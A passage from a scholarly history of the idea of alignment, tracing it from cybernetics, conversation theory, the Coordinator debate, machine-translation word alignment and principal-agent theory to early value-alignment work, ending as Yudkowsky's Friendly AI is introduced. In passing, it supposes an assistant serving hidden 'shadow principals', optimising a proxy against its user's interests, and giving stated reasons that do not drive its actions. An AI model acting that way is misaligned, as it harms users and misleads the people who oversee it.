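Shannon's measure of information leaves out what a message is about, and the British physicist Donald MacKay wanted to bring meaning back into the theory. *Information, Mechanism and Meaning* (MacKay, 1969) collects papers he had mostly given at conferences in the 1950s and 1960s.

MacKay started from the fact that people are always ready to do certain things in certain circumstances, such as opening an umbrella if it rains. A message can change this readiness. He defined its meaning to a receiver as the selection it makes from all the states of readiness the receiver could be in. A meaningless message selects none of them, and an ambiguous one could select more than one. "Clear my Friday" is ambiguous because it could make a calendar assistant ready to cancel meetings, delete old entries or refuse new invitations.

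Suppose the assistant considers these three readings equally likely. By Shannon's measure, the user removes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of uncertainty whether she replies "I mean cancel them" or "I mean accept nothing new". For MacKay, the two replies differ in meaning because they prepare the assistant to do different things.

Readiness to act does not always lead to action. If the user mentions on Tuesday that a colleague is coming by train on Friday, the assistant may do nothing. Her remark still had a meaning if the assistant would now warn her before cancelling Friday's meeting. Meaning is therefore hard to observe, because it depends on what a receiver would do in situations that may never arise.

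MacKay also distinguished the meaning a speaker intends from the effect a message has on its receiver. He treated a question as a sign that the asker's readiness is incomplete and an invitation to complete it. An assistant that asks "Shall I tell people?" therefore shows its user where it needs help. If it doesn't ask, she needs another way to find out whether her message had the effect she intended.

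### Pask's teachback

Gordon Pask, an English cybernetician, developed a procedure for this. He had begun by building machines, including Musicolour, from the mid-1950s. *Questions for conversation theory or conversation theory in one hour* (Pangaro, 2017) describes how Musicolour turned a pianist's playing into a light show. If she stayed in one range of pitch for more than 10 or 15 seconds, the lights responded less and less until she played something different. Musicolour changed what it responded to, and the pianist changed what she was trying to do, whereas a thermostat keeps to the temperature somebody has set.

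Pask set out his conversation theory in two long books of 1975 and 1976. According to Pangaro, who worked with him, Pask thought that a conversation had taken place only if it had changed somebody's understanding, concepts, intentions or values. Otherwise the parties had merely exchanged messages. To test for understanding, he used *teachback*, which works as follows:

1. One party explains a topic and shows how to derive it from other topics.
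2. The other explains the topic back in her own way, since repeating the words would prove little.
3. She also shows how she would derive it.
4. They compare their explanations and derivations, and go round again if these do not match. Only when they match do the two have what Pask called an agreement over an understanding.

The derivations can match without being the same. Suppose A and B are discussing circles. A derives the topic *T* from *P* and *Q*, a compass and a flat surface. B derives it from *R* and *S*, perhaps a peg and a piece of string. They agree once each can follow the other's method as well as their own, so that either pair of topics yields the circle they share:

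$$(P^{*}, Q^{*}) \rightarrow T^{*} \leftarrow (R^{*}, S^{*})$$

The asterisks mark what A and B have in common. A may also remember pricking a finger on a compass at school, but that memory is not part of *T*\*.

The calendar assistant could use teachback before acting. It might say, "You want me to cancel five meetings and write to everyone, because you'll be away on Friday." The user replies that the task is right but the reason is wrong, because she will be at her desk finishing a report. Both reasons lead to the same five cancellations, so an assistant that explained only the task would have seemed to understand her. But if a client offered a phone call instead of a meeting, the assistant would accept if it believed she was away and decline if it knew about the report.

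The user may also change her mind. If the assistant points out that a colleague has already bought a train ticket, she may decide to see him and write the report in the afternoon. The user and the assistant have then agreed on a purpose that neither had at the start, which is not how value-loading is meant to work.

A weakness of teachback is that people can recite reasons they do not understand. A language model can likewise give a sensible reason that has no influence on what it does next. In Pask's laboratory, students could demonstrate their understanding by building a working model, which is harder to fake. The user of a language model would learn more by asking what it would do if the client offered a phone call, and more still by seeing what it did. Teachback is also slow. Clark's tangram players usually managed with an "okay", and few people would want to examine their assistant on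 every appointment.

Pask claimed that his theory did much more than offer a good test. Pangaro explains that Pask believed conversation conserves consciousness, much as physical processes conserve mass and energy. Pask meant that people carry their agreements forward and remain changed by them. That is plausible, but a conservation law needs a quantity measurable before and after, and Pangaro does not identify one.

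### Maturana and von Foerster

The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana described language as a coordination of coordinated behaviour. Two people who lift a table together coordinate their behaviour. If one says "lift when I nod", they also coordinate how they will coordinate. In Maturana's view, a message only triggers a change in the listener, whose own structure determines the change, so words do not carry meanings from one head to another. Pangaro uses Maturana's word "trigger" in his account of Pask because "input" would suggest that something passes from speaker to listener. The claim usefully directs attention to what people do after they have spoken, but it is hard to test. An observer can redescribe almost any successful conversation in these terms, and can always explain a failed one by saying that the listener's structure was different.

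Heinz von Foerster, a physicist from Vienna who ran a cybernetics laboratory at the University of Illinois, wanted cybernetics to include observers. He argued that they choose which distinctions to draw and are therefore responsible for their descriptions. This is a moral claim, so no experiment could prove it. A developer who calls the calendar assistant aligned has chosen to look at the satisfied user and not at the colleague waiting in the lobby. Von Foerster also proposed the rule that one should always act to increase the number of choices. The rule is hard to test, and also hard to apply, because clearing a Friday gives the user more choices and five other people fewer, and he gave no way of adding them up.

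### Licklider and Taylor on comparing models

In 1968, J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who had both directed the Pentagon office that funded much of American computing research, published *The Computer as a Communication Device*. They saw communication as cooperative modelling, in which people compare their mental models of something and revise them until they agree well enough to act. They thought engineers were wrong to treat it as moving information from one place to another. Models inside people's heads are difficult to compare, so Licklider and Taylor proposed putting them on a computer screen that everyone could see and alter. The calendar assistant could do this by showing Friday with five meetings crossed out and five draft apologies underneath, so that the user would notice at once if the apologies were missing.

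They also imagined a program called OLIVER, which would act for its owner on a computer network. It would take notes and keep a record of her friends and her "value structure", including what she would do for whom and with what priority. They expected people to tailor such programs, which would also change with experience. They gave no method for checking whether OLIVER's record of its owner's values was correct, although the shared models they had recommended for people would have been a good place to start.

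### The conversation for action

Terry Winograd, a computer scientist, and Fernando Flores, a former minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile, published *Understanding Computers and Cognition* in 1986. The book combined Maturana's ideas with speech act theory, in which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle had studied what people do by speaking, such as promising or apologising. In this case, then, a cybernetic account of language did influence software design. Jones (2009) traces Winograd and Flores's approach and two others in design to a common circle of systems theorists.

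Their central idea was the *conversation for action*. It has these steps, according to Winograd (1987), in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*:

1. A makes a request. Each party understands it as having certain *conditions of satisfaction*, which B must meet.
2. B promises to meet them, declines, or makes a counter-offer. A can accept a counter-offer, cancel the request or reply with another.
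3. B does what he promised, which is not itself part of the conversation, and reports that he has finished.
4. A declares that she is satisfied, which completes the conversation, or rejects the report, in which case B's promise still stands.

At any stage, either party can propose different conditions or back out. A conversation can therefore be complete without anyone being satisfied, for example, when A withdraws her request.

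If the calendar assistant reports "Done" after deleting five entries, the user can reject the report and say that she also wanted it to tell people. Winograd expected such disputes, writing that conditions of satisfaction are not objective facts and that the parties may interpret them differently and have to discuss them again. His scheme does not specify what anyone should request, or what B should do if a request would harm someone else.

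Action Technologies, the company where Flores worked, built The Coordinator on this scheme for IBM personal computers. Its users chose "Request" or "Offer" from a menu instead of just writing a message. After "Request", the program displayed "What is your request?" and accepted any text without trying to interpret it, so two people who often had lunch together could write only "Noon?" It then prompted for dates by which the other person should reply and finish. The recipient's menu included "Promise", "Counter-offer" and "Decline". Once she had promised, "Decline" disappeared, and she could report completion or cancel. The program could list every promise she had not yet kept.

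Flores, Graves and colleagues (1988), in *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction*, held that people everywhere coordinate their work through requests and promises, even if they express them differently. When programmers adapted the Coordinator for Italy, they were told to avoid the Italian word for "request" because only the government requests things and other people invite. Flores and colleagues designed the program for workplaces in which people's overall interests coincide and their roles are fairly settled, conditions that Lewis would have recognised.

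### Suchman's objection and Winograd's reply

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, criticised the Coordinator in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), a conference paper that a journal reprinted in 1994. She argued that building speech act categories into software brings an "agenda of discipline and control" over the people who use it.

She drew partly on conversation analysts, who have found that a speaker's intention takes shape as listeners respond, sometimes mid-sentence. Someone may mention a problem to a colleague without having decided whether to ask for help, and decide on seeing the colleague's face. In the Coordinator, the sender has to choose a label for the message before the colleague has read any of it. The program then keeps a record that others can use to hold both people to account.

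Suchman was mainly concerned with who had chosen the labels. She borrowed an example from the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who noticed that adults classified young drivers as "teenagers", while the young drivers called themselves "hotrodders" and enforced their own rules about who counted as one. People who control a set of categories have some control over the people it describes. Flores and colleagues had written that teaching people to distinguish requests from promises would help them manage their actions in a less "panicked, confused atmosphere". Suchman asked what was wrong with the distinctions office workers already made, and who thought their offices were confused.

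Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied with a story about his grandfather, who ran a small business by putting customers' money in one pocket and paying suppliers out of it. This worked until the business grew and he needed proper accounts, partly because the tax authorities wanted more than somebody's memory of the transactions. Winograd argued that large organisations need standard ways to record commitments for the same reason they need standard bookkeeping, and that people who never meet could not work together without them. He had claimed only that requests and promises are useful for building tools, not that they explain everything in a conversation.

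He conceded, however, that explicit commitments suit some workplaces better than others, that the people who do the work must help design the categories, and that it is dangerous to believe any set of categories captures everything that matters to them.

Winograd's argument is persuasive where colleagues never meet, but his comparison with bookkeeping has a weakness that he, Flores and their colleagues had already pointed out. Labelling a message "Request" changes the message, whereas recording a customer's ten-dollar payment does not change the payment. They observed that the Coordinator makes it hard to suggest something tentatively and see how people react, and that readers of even an unlabelled note can tell that the sender chose not to make a request. They compared this to the difference between glancing at your watch and saying "I request that you leave."

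Suchman (1995), in *Speech Acts and Voices*, acknowledged that she had based her criticism on the designers' writings and had not studied the program in use. She accepted that categories can help people as well as constrain them, and said she did not object to generalisation as such. She questioned the assumption that organisations simply come to need systems like the Coordinator as they grow, and asked who produces the categories and makes them effective. She argued that an organisation has no single measure of effective coordination because its members have different and sometimes conflicting interests. She also wrote that both senses of "discipline", punishment by an authority and the shared practice of a group, involve "an alignment of activity within some moral order". She was concerned with whether that order comes from outside the group or from its members. Her use of "alignment" is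 close to Stokes and Hewitt's, but she also asked who decides what the culture requires.

Her question applies to Pask's teachback too. A teacher and a student can reach genuine agreement about a topic that only the teacher chose. If the user's employer had configured her calendar assistant, the assistant might discuss at length how to clear Friday but never whether her manager should see her reason for clearing it.

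### What became of the ideas

Evidence about the Coordinator in use is thin and mixed. Winograd and Flores, describing their own product, reported that managers of large software projects had found it greatly improved productivity. In other field reports that Suchman cites, users adopted some features and ignored others. *Computer Support* (2021), an archive's copy of a report from about 1990, describes a trial by the telephone company Pacific Bell with 15 employees in different places and jobs. They had no major difficulties, but many disliked the structured language and the emphasis on action. After a four-hour course, each employee still needed at least two more hours with a support worker. Satisfied users elsewhere blamed such negative reactions mainly on the amount of training the program required.

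Winograd's experience supports part of Suchman's case. By 1994 he had found that programs of this type worked much better for managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than for organising the work of researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. The engineers already worked with forms and fixed procedures, whereas people used to ordinary email were more likely to feel that the structure was forced on them. Flores and colleagues had also found that the Coordinator succeeded best among people who were confident of their position and knew which requests they could safely refuse. Suchman had worried about less secure employees, who have more reason to keep their commitments vague.

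The approach outlasted the product, and developers used it in systems that route documents and arrange meetings when a company hires staff. A retrospective in Communications of the ACM calls the conversation for action a significant contribution to research on cooperative work.

Pask's influence is harder to trace. Nicholas Negroponte hired him as a consultant to his Architecture Machine Group at MIT, the predecessor of the Media Lab, and Pask contributed a full statement of his theory to Negroponte's book *Soft Architecture Machines*. One of his diagrams shows a human designer and a computer developing and exchanging goals. Pangaro admits that the diagram was hardly a blueprint for a working machine and cannot say whether Negroponte got the idea of computers as design partners from Pask. He credits conversation theory with an influence on educational psychology and software design but also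 calls it "little known", and says that too few people have read the two books. Learning Discourses' *Conversation Theory* likewise finds relatively few published commentaries, most of them complimentary, so the theory has had little critical testing.

Language models have given designers new reasons to think of computing as conversation, but work from 2025 and 2026 that applies Pask's theory to these models is hard to find. *Co-Disclosing the Computer* (2026) draws on Donald Schön's account of how designers work. According to Schön, a designer makes a move, such as drawing a line, and the situation "talks back" through consequences she may not have intended. She sees them and makes another move. The paper treats a user's request to a language model as such a move. The user who asks for a clear Friday would look at the assistant's proposal, notice the colleague on the train and ask for something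 else.

Schön meant "conversation" as a metaphor, and *Co-Disclosing the Computer* adopts his version partly to avoid treating the computer as a person. The user can revise her purpose without assuming that the machine has understood it. But a drawing cannot explain why it looks as it does, so a designer who treats the assistant like a drawing has no reason to ask for its derivation. In Pask's procedure, asking for the derivation is how she would discover that the assistant's output assumes she is travelling.

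## Alignment of words and sequences in machine translation

While Winograd and Suchman were arguing about how people reach agreements at work, researchers at IBM were using "alignment" to mean matching the words in a text with the corresponding words in its translation, which involves no agreement between people. They needed to do this so that computers could learn to translate. This matching of texts is the oldest common use of the word in language technology. Some of the people who later worked on it also worked on AI alignment, so it is tempting to look there for the origin of the AI term.

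### Matching sentences, then words

In 1949 Warren Weaver suggested that computers might translate by using codebreakers' methods and the new theory of communication, but computers were then far too weak. Forty years later IBM had better machines and a large supply of text in two languages, the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. The first job was to match the sentences with their translations. In 1991 two teams did this without needing to look at what the words were. The team at IBM compared the number of words in each sentence, and the other team compared the number of characters.

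Pairing the words is harder. *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown et al., 1990) introduced the idea of an alignment between a sentence and its translation. *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1993) developed the idea into a series of five models. An alignment is a set of connections between words. In an example from the 1993 paper, "And the program has been implemented" translates *Le programme a été mis en application*. "Implemented" connects to the last three French words, and "And" connects to nothing.

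They gave every possible alignment some probability of being correct, even one that connects all seven French words to "And". Six English and seven French words have 42 possible connections between them. Each can be present or absent, so there are 2⁴² possible alignments, or more than four trillion. The models allow each French word at most one connection, which still leaves 7⁷ alignments, or 823,543.

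The alignments were a means to an end. To translate a French sentence *f*, the program looks for the English sentence *e* that gives the highest value of

$$P(e)\,P(f \mid e)$$

The first factor is higher for good English, whatever it is about. The second is higher for English sentences whose words account for the French ones, even if the English is bad. Estimating the second factor requires the probability that each word corresponds to each word of the other language. Brown and colleagues admitted that their equation was "fanciful at best" as a description of how people translate.

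### Learning from two phrases

A program could count how often *das* goes with "the" if it had the right alignments, and it could use those counts to work out which alignments are likely. At first it has neither the alignments nor the counts, so it starts with a guess and then improves it.

Suppose it has only two German phrases and their translations, *das Haus* / "the house" and *das Buch* / "the book". The simplest of the five models, Model 1, ignores word order. It also adds an empty word to account for words with no counterpart, which this example leaves out. At the start, each German word is equally likely to yield any of the three English words. The program then takes these steps:

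1. For each English word, it divides one count among the German words in the same phrase, in proportion to their current probabilities of yielding that word.
2. It adds up the counts for each pair of words over both phrases.
3. It divides each result by the German word's total, so that the word's probabilities add up to 1.
4. It goes back to the first step with the new probabilities.

In the first round, every English word splits its count evenly. *Das* gets 1/2 from "the" in each phrase, 1/2 from "house" and 1/2 from "book", for a total of 2. "The" accounts for 1 of that, so its probability given *das* is 1/2, while "house" and "book" get 1/4 each. *Haus* gets 1/2 from "the" and 1/2 from "house", so each has a probability of 1/2.

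In the second round, "the" still splits evenly, but "house" does not. The share that goes to *Haus* is

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/4} = \frac{2}{3}$$

and *das* gets the other 1/3. The counts for *das* are now 1 for "the" and 1/3 each for "house" and "book", so "the" has a probability of 1 ÷ 5/3 = 3/5. For *Haus*, the counts are 1/2 for "the" and 2/3 for "house", which gives "house" a probability of 4/7.

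| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" given *das* | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 9/13 |
| "house" given *das* | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 2/13 |
| "the" given *Haus* | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/7 | 9/25 |
| "house" given *Haus* | 1/3 | 1/2 | 4/7 | 16/25 |

With more rounds, the probabilities of "the" given *das* and "house" given *Haus* approach 1. The program matches *Haus* correctly without a dictionary, although *Haus* occurs only once, in a phrase whose translation contains both "the" and "house". It can do this because *das* and "the" also occur together in the phrase about the book, which makes "house" the more likely match for *Haus*. If the program had only the first phrase to learn from, all the probabilities would stay at 1/2.

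In Lewis's signalling game, early luck can decide which code the players adopt. In Model 1, by contrast, the starting guesses don't affect the outcome as long as none of them is zero, according to Brown and colleagues, because the program is finding a correspondence that the translators already created. The later models add information about word positions and about how many words each word tends to produce. "Only", for example, can become *seulement*, the two words *ne … que*, or nothing.

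### Alignment inside a neural network

By 2014 several groups were trying to translate with a single neural network. Early versions, including one by Ilya Sutskever and colleagues, read the whole sentence, compressed it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and wrote the translation from that list. Translation quality fell on long sentences. One such network translated a sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients to hospital "based on his status as a health care worker". In its French version, the right was based on the state of his health.

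Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, gave the network a way to look back at the original. It keeps a separate list of numbers, *h*ⱼ, for each source word *j*. Before it writes word *i* of the translation, a small additional network, the *alignment model*, gives each source word a score *e*ᵢⱼ for how well it matches what should come next. The network turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to mix the lists:

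$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,e_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{\,e_{ik}}}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

If two source words have scores of 1 and 0, for instance, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The result, *c*ᵢ, helps the network choose the next word. The network learns the alignments along with the rest of the model, without being shown correct ones, because useful weights lead to better translations.

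This is a *soft* alignment, since a word can connect to several others to different degrees. Bahdanau and colleagues illustrate the advantage with "the man", which their network translated as *l'homme*. A hard alignment connects "the" to *l'* and "man" to *homme*. But a translator has to know what comes after "the" to choose among *le*, *la*, *les* and *l'*. The soft alignment lets the network look at both words.

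On a test set of 3,003 sentences, the new network scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while a similar network without alignment scored 17.82. Moses, an older statistical system that had learned from an extra 418 million words of text, scored 33.30. A version of the new network with more training narrowly beat Moses, by 36.15 to 35.63, but only on sentences with no words unknown to the network.

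Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that their method "implements a mechanism of attention", and the name *attention* stuck. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues made attention the main component of a new kind of network, the transformer, in which words can also attend to other words in the same text. This lets a network use attention without a second text to align. Most large language models are based on transformers, so a chatbot that developers align with RLHF usually contains a descendant of translation alignment, though hardly anyone now calls attention alignment.

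### From patterns to values

*Desired behaviors* (Schwerzmann and Campolo, 2025) covers both senses of the word and distinguishes four levels of alignment in work on language models. The first is the matching of sequences, as in translation. The second is how people judge the outputs of a model that has learned only to continue text, and the third is the further training that developers use to correct such a model. The fourth is the philosophical debate about machines that might endanger humanity.

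Schwerzmann and Campolo's main distinction is between an "is" normativity of patterns and an "ought" normativity of values. A model learns patterns from its training text, such as that "she" comes before "is" and not "are". Developers then add values, such as truthfulness, through examples that people have written or judged. Hristova and colleagues draw a similar distinction between statistical and social norms, but Schwerzmann and Campolo insist that the patterns are not neutral either, because people produced and selected the text.

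They also argue that the "ought" comes late, because developers often discover what they want from a model only when its behaviour disappoints them. The best example is "hallucination", a word that researchers on automatic summaries applied to text unfaithful to the source document. The same researchers noted that in open-ended conversation a model has to produce material that is not in its input. Whether adding such material counts as a fault therefore depends on the task, and one model may perform thousands of tasks its developers never planned for.

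This is persuasive about hallucination, but less so about values in general. People expected honest answers to their questions long before chatbots existed, so a developer who first thinks of truthfulness after a model has invented a court case has rediscovered an old value.

Schwerzmann and Campolo also distinguish mutual alignment, in which soldiers in a rank position themselves relative to one another, from alignment with a fixed power, as when a country joins a Cold War bloc. They consider fine-tuning, the further training of a model, mostly mutual, because people also adapt by formulating values that a machine can learn. But OpenAI screened the 40 contractors who wrote and judged examples for InstructGPT, partly for agreement with its researchers' judgements. The contractors then helped to move the model towards those judgements, which looks more like alignment with a fixed power.

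This objection does not refute the article's political complaint. Schwerzmann and Campolo think that talk of alignment turns a dispute over who may decide how AI behaves into an engineering problem. OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem in August 2025, when it published work on "collective alignment" and wrote that no single person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone. In *What ought AI do?*, Beer builds on Schwerzmann and Campolo's article and doubts that wider consultation is enough. He draws on the sociologist Georg Simmel, who held that what people ought to do is part of how they live, not something fixed outside their lives. A company that asks the public how AI should behave, records the answers and trains a model on them has already begun to change what people expect.

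### Whether one use came from the other

The four levels run from translation to the fear of superintelligence, but they are not in chronological order, so they don't show each meaning developing from the one before. Schwerzmann and Campolo's examples at the fourth level include Russell's and Bostrom's writings of 2014, while their main example of the third is InstructGPT, from 2022. They trace the phrase "value alignment" to Russell and suggest an earlier source in management books such as Peter Senge's *The Fifth Discipline* (1990), where alignment means that a team comes to share a purpose. They give translation a smaller role, and think the AI term "resonated" with machine learning researchers partly because the researchers already used "alignment" for problems like matching a sentence to its translation.

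Some of the same researchers are connected to both uses. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the 2014 translation paper and led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses "alignment" in the AI sense. Sutskever, whose translation network Bahdanau and colleagues set out to improve, announced a "superalignment" project at OpenAI with Jan Leike in 2023. The AI term was already about nine years old by then, so Sutskever's project isn't evidence of where it came from.

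Better evidence would be a text in which someone takes one use from the other. Schwerzmann and Campolo's example of the technical sense is a 2015 paper by Cho, Courville and Bengio on translating sentences and describing images. It shows that researchers knew the word, but not that anyone carried it over to values. The InstructGPT paper would have been a natural place to make the connection, since it applies the AI term to a language model. But the passage that Schwerzmann and Campolo quote compares two objectives, not texts. It calls the model's training objective "misaligned" because predicting the next word on a web page differs from following instructions helpfully and safely. *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* (2025) likewise cites Wiener, not a translator, when it calls alignment a long-standing concern in AI.

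Schwerzmann and Campolo may still be right that familiarity helped the term spread. Someone could test this by checking whether researchers who had worked on translation took up the AI term sooner than those who had worked on, say, robots.

The two kinds of alignment also do different things. A German assistant could receive "Clear my Friday" as *Sag meine Termine am Freitag ab*, which tells it to cancel Friday's appointments, or as *Halt mir den Freitag frei*, which tells it to keep Friday free. A program could align the words of either version with the English, but if the user only wanted to avoid new meetings, the first version would still get her existing ones cancelled. Word alignment shows which words correspond in an existing translation, but not whether the translator understood what the user wanted.

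The mathematics is a stronger link between machine translation and AI alignment than the shared word, but it too can suggest that one field borrowed from the other when it may not have. When there are only two source words, Bahdanau and colleagues' formula for the weights is the same as the one a reward model uses to predict which of two outputs a person will prefer. The formula is a standard way to turn scores into probabilities, and researchers in either field could have found it in a statistics textbook.

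"Alignment" was even easier to find, because to align things is to bring them into line or into a suitable position relative to each other. Computer scientists who work with databases use the word in another sense. To them, an *ontology* is a formal description of the kinds of things in some domain and how they are related, and *ontology alignment* means working out which entries in two ontologies correspond. If two companies merge, someone may have to establish that a "meeting" in one calendar system is a kind of "event" in the other, and that "attendees" in the first are "participants" in the second. This resembles word alignment more than value alignment does, because it also matches the parts of two existing structures. But people who matched lists of concepts could have taken the word from ordinary English, as could people who wanted a machine's goals to match their own.

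## Delegation, value alignment and value-loading before 2014

Principal-agent theory in economics deals with delegation, where one person needs another to act as the first would wish. AI researchers drew on it explicitly when they wrote about "value alignment" in 2002, more than a decade before the phrase caught on.

### The principal-agent problem

In the principal–agent problem, a *principal* delegates a task to an *agent* whose interests may differ from the principal's. EBSCO's *Principal–agent problem (agency dilemma)* gives the example of shareholders, who own a company, and the managers who run it. The problem also arises when a homeowner sells through an estate agent. Suppose the agent earns a 2 per cent commission, and another month of viewings would raise the price by £10,000. The owner would gain £9,800 and the agent £200. If the agent values the time this would take her at more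 than £200, she will advise the owner to accept the offer he already has. He can't easily judge this advice, because she knows the market better.

Economists mostly tried to fix this through the contract. If the owner promises the agent half of anything above the present offer, she earns £5,000 for the extra month and will do the viewings. She still cares only about her own income, but it now depends on his getting what he wants.

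Adam Smith complained in 1776 that company directors could not be expected to watch over other people's money as anxiously as their own. Stephen Ross analysed the problem formally in 1973, and Michael Jensen and William Meckling applied it to the firm in 1976, writing of using incentives and monitoring to limit an agent's "divergences" from the principal's interest. In 1989 Kathleen Eisenhardt, reviewing the theory for management scholars, wrote that pay tied to results could "coalign" the preferences of agents with those of the principal, so this usage dates back to at least 1989. But "preferences" is a loose word here, since the contract changes which action best serves the agent's preferences, not the preferences themselves.

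Incentives can also reward the wrong thing. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying for the part of a job one can measure may draw effort away from the parts one can't. Teachers paid by test results, for example, may neglect whatever the tests leave out. The calendar assistant could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it has two ways of clearing its user's Friday:

| | Hours freed | Cost in broken commitments | Value to the user |
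|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel everything | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Move only internal meetings | 5 | 1 | 4 |

An assistant that counts hours will cancel everything, although the user would rather it had done nothing at all.

A program may serve somebody other than its user, even though it has no interests of its own. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) call developers, platform providers and advertisers "shadow principals". For example, if a video-call company paid the developer of an AI assistant, the assistant might turn meetings into video calls that nobody wanted.

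### User-agent value alignment

In 2002 AAAI, the main American society for AI research, held a symposium called *Safe Learning Agents*, with topics ranging from driver assistance to learning in monkeys. The term "value alignment" was already in the title of one paper, *User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Shachter, 2002). Shapiro and Shachter started from the principal-agent problem, with the user as principal and the machine as agent. They added that, unlike a homeowner and an estate agent, a user and a machine "lack a common problem frame". For example, a program may have only the times and titles of meetings to go on, while a human assistant also knows what a client is.

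Shapiro and Shachter's work clearly descends from economics, because they named the economic problem they were adapting. Daniel Shapiro was well placed to adapt it. He has a doctorate in management science and engineering from Stanford and a master's degree in AI from MIT, according to SERC's *Daniel Shapiro*.

A year later, Shapiro and Gervasio summarised the main result in *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, crediting it to Shapiro's 2001 doctoral thesis. The result depends on two kinds of alignment. An agent has *structural* alignment with a user if it can affect her utility only through features of the world that its own reward also takes into account, and *functional* alignment if it always chooses the action she prefers. Shapiro and Gervasio held that designers can always establish structural alignment, and can then adjust the agent's reward to produce functional alignment.

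A short derivation shows why. Let *a* be the agent's action, *x* the features that its reward depends on, and *y* whatever determines the user's utility *U*. Structural alignment means that anyone who knows *x* learns nothing more about *y* from hearing which action the agent took:

$$P(y \mid x, a) = P(y \mid x)$$

The designers then set the agent's reward for each *x* to the utility the user can expect when *x* is the case:

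$$R(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, U(y)$$

Averaging this reward over the situations that an action might bring about gives

$$\sum_x P(x \mid a)\, R(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid a)\, U(y)$$

The left side is the reward the agent expects from the action, and the right side is the utility the user expects from it. If the agent and the user agree on the probabilities, the two sides are equal for every action, so the best action for the agent is also the best for the user.

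Designers can always meet the structural condition by letting *x* include everything the agent does and observes. The action is then part of *x*, so specifying it separately adds no information. But someone must then assess the user's expected utility for every combination of actions and observations. If each of 20 meetings can be kept, moved or cancelled, there are about 3.5 billion combinations of actions alone. Shapiro and Gervasio admitted that this assessment "can become quite large" unless the designers find a few good *surrogates*, features the agent can perceive that stand in for the ones the user cares about.

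"Always possible" is therefore a weaker claim than it seems. The proof shows that a suitable reward function exists, but people still have to supply the numbers. It also assumes that the user has a utility function, and McCulloch's example of circular preferences shows that not everyone need have one.

The assistant that counts hours fails the structural condition because its actions also affect the user through broken commitments, which its reward doesn't count. Suppose its designers subtract a penalty for cancelling external meetings. Any penalty above 3 brings the score for cancelling everything below 5, so the assistant will move only the internal meetings. A penalty of 9, plus a penalty of 1 for disturbing the internal meetings, would reproduce the user's values of −2 and 4 exactly.

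None of this helps if the assistant can't tell which meetings are external. It might use a surrogate, such as whether everyone invited has a company email address. But if the company has given a client a guest address, the assistant will classify her meeting as internal and move it along with the rest. A larger penalty makes no difference, because the assistant won't apply it to her meeting.

The method allows for such mistakes, but only on average. Suppose that on one Friday in ten the address check fails, and moving every meeting that looks internal turns out as badly as cancelling everything. The policy is then worth

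$$0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times (-2) = 3.4$$

to the user, which is better than the 0 she gets if the assistant does nothing. A functionally aligned assistant with no better option will follow this policy every week and upset the client on the tenth. Shapiro and Gervasio wrote of a "be all you can be" guarantee, meaning that an aligned agent does everything it can to maximise its user's utility. They thought that people would be readier to trust such an agent because they could know this before they deployed it. What the agent can do, however, depends on what it can perceive.

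### Rewards on a simulated motorway

Shapiro and his colleagues had also tested how much an agent's reward affects its behaviour. They simulated a three-lane motorway with several hundred cars, one of which could learn, and gave that car the same driving skills each time but a different reward. The "airport driver" lost points for straying from its target speed, and the "safe driver" for nearly hitting another car. The "goldfish driver", named for the imaginary fishbowl it carried, lost points for changing speed or lane, while the "reckless driver" earned points for near misses.

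The rewards produced very different drivers, sometimes unexpected ones. Although it was not rewarded for tailgating, the goldfish driver followed the car in front more closely than any of the others, because a driver that avoids braking tends to creep up on slower traffic. The reckless driver never simply rammed the car in front, but only because its program made it brake in an emergency. It could pursue its reward only when the program left it a choice. Much of the safety in these experiments thus came from rules that the agent could not change.

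All of this happened before the user began working with the agent. Shapiro and Gervasio also wanted the user to be able to correct the agent during use. A passenger in an automated limousine could call out "Slow down!", and the car would adjust its values so that it needed fewer reminders. They planned to borrow the technique from INCA, a program that helped people schedule responses to hazardous material spills. INCA offered several schedules, recorded which one the user picked, and adjusted a numerical function to fit the user's choices. RLHF also fits a function to people's choices, but this similarity doesn't show that its developers knew of INCA.

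Shapiro and Gervasio wrote that "the issue here is communication", because people and machines perceive the world in different terms. A 2004 symposium abstract similarly argued that autonomous systems seem risky because they represent their users' interests poorly, and it offered a practical method for aligning agents' objective functions with human utility. The abstract best fits the paper "Communicating Values to Autonomous Agents", which AAAI's *Interaction between Humans and Autonomous Systems over Extended Operation* lists without an author. Shapiro probably wrote the abstract, since the argument and some of the wording are his.

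Shapiro used "communication" in a much narrower sense than Clark or Pask did. The user has to convey her utility to the machine in a form it can represent, but she learns nothing from the machine about what she ought to want. His account of alignment is still the closest early match for the modern phrase, because it involves a user, a machine, an objective and a worry about trust.

### Friendly AI and extrapolated volition

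Eliezer Yudkowsky was meanwhile writing about machines that might improve themselves until they were far more intelligent than people. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he proposed that such a machine should treat its current goals as uncertain approximations, and what its programmers told it as evidence about the right goals. It would then have a reason to accept corrections, which a machine that took its first goals as final would treat as obstacles.

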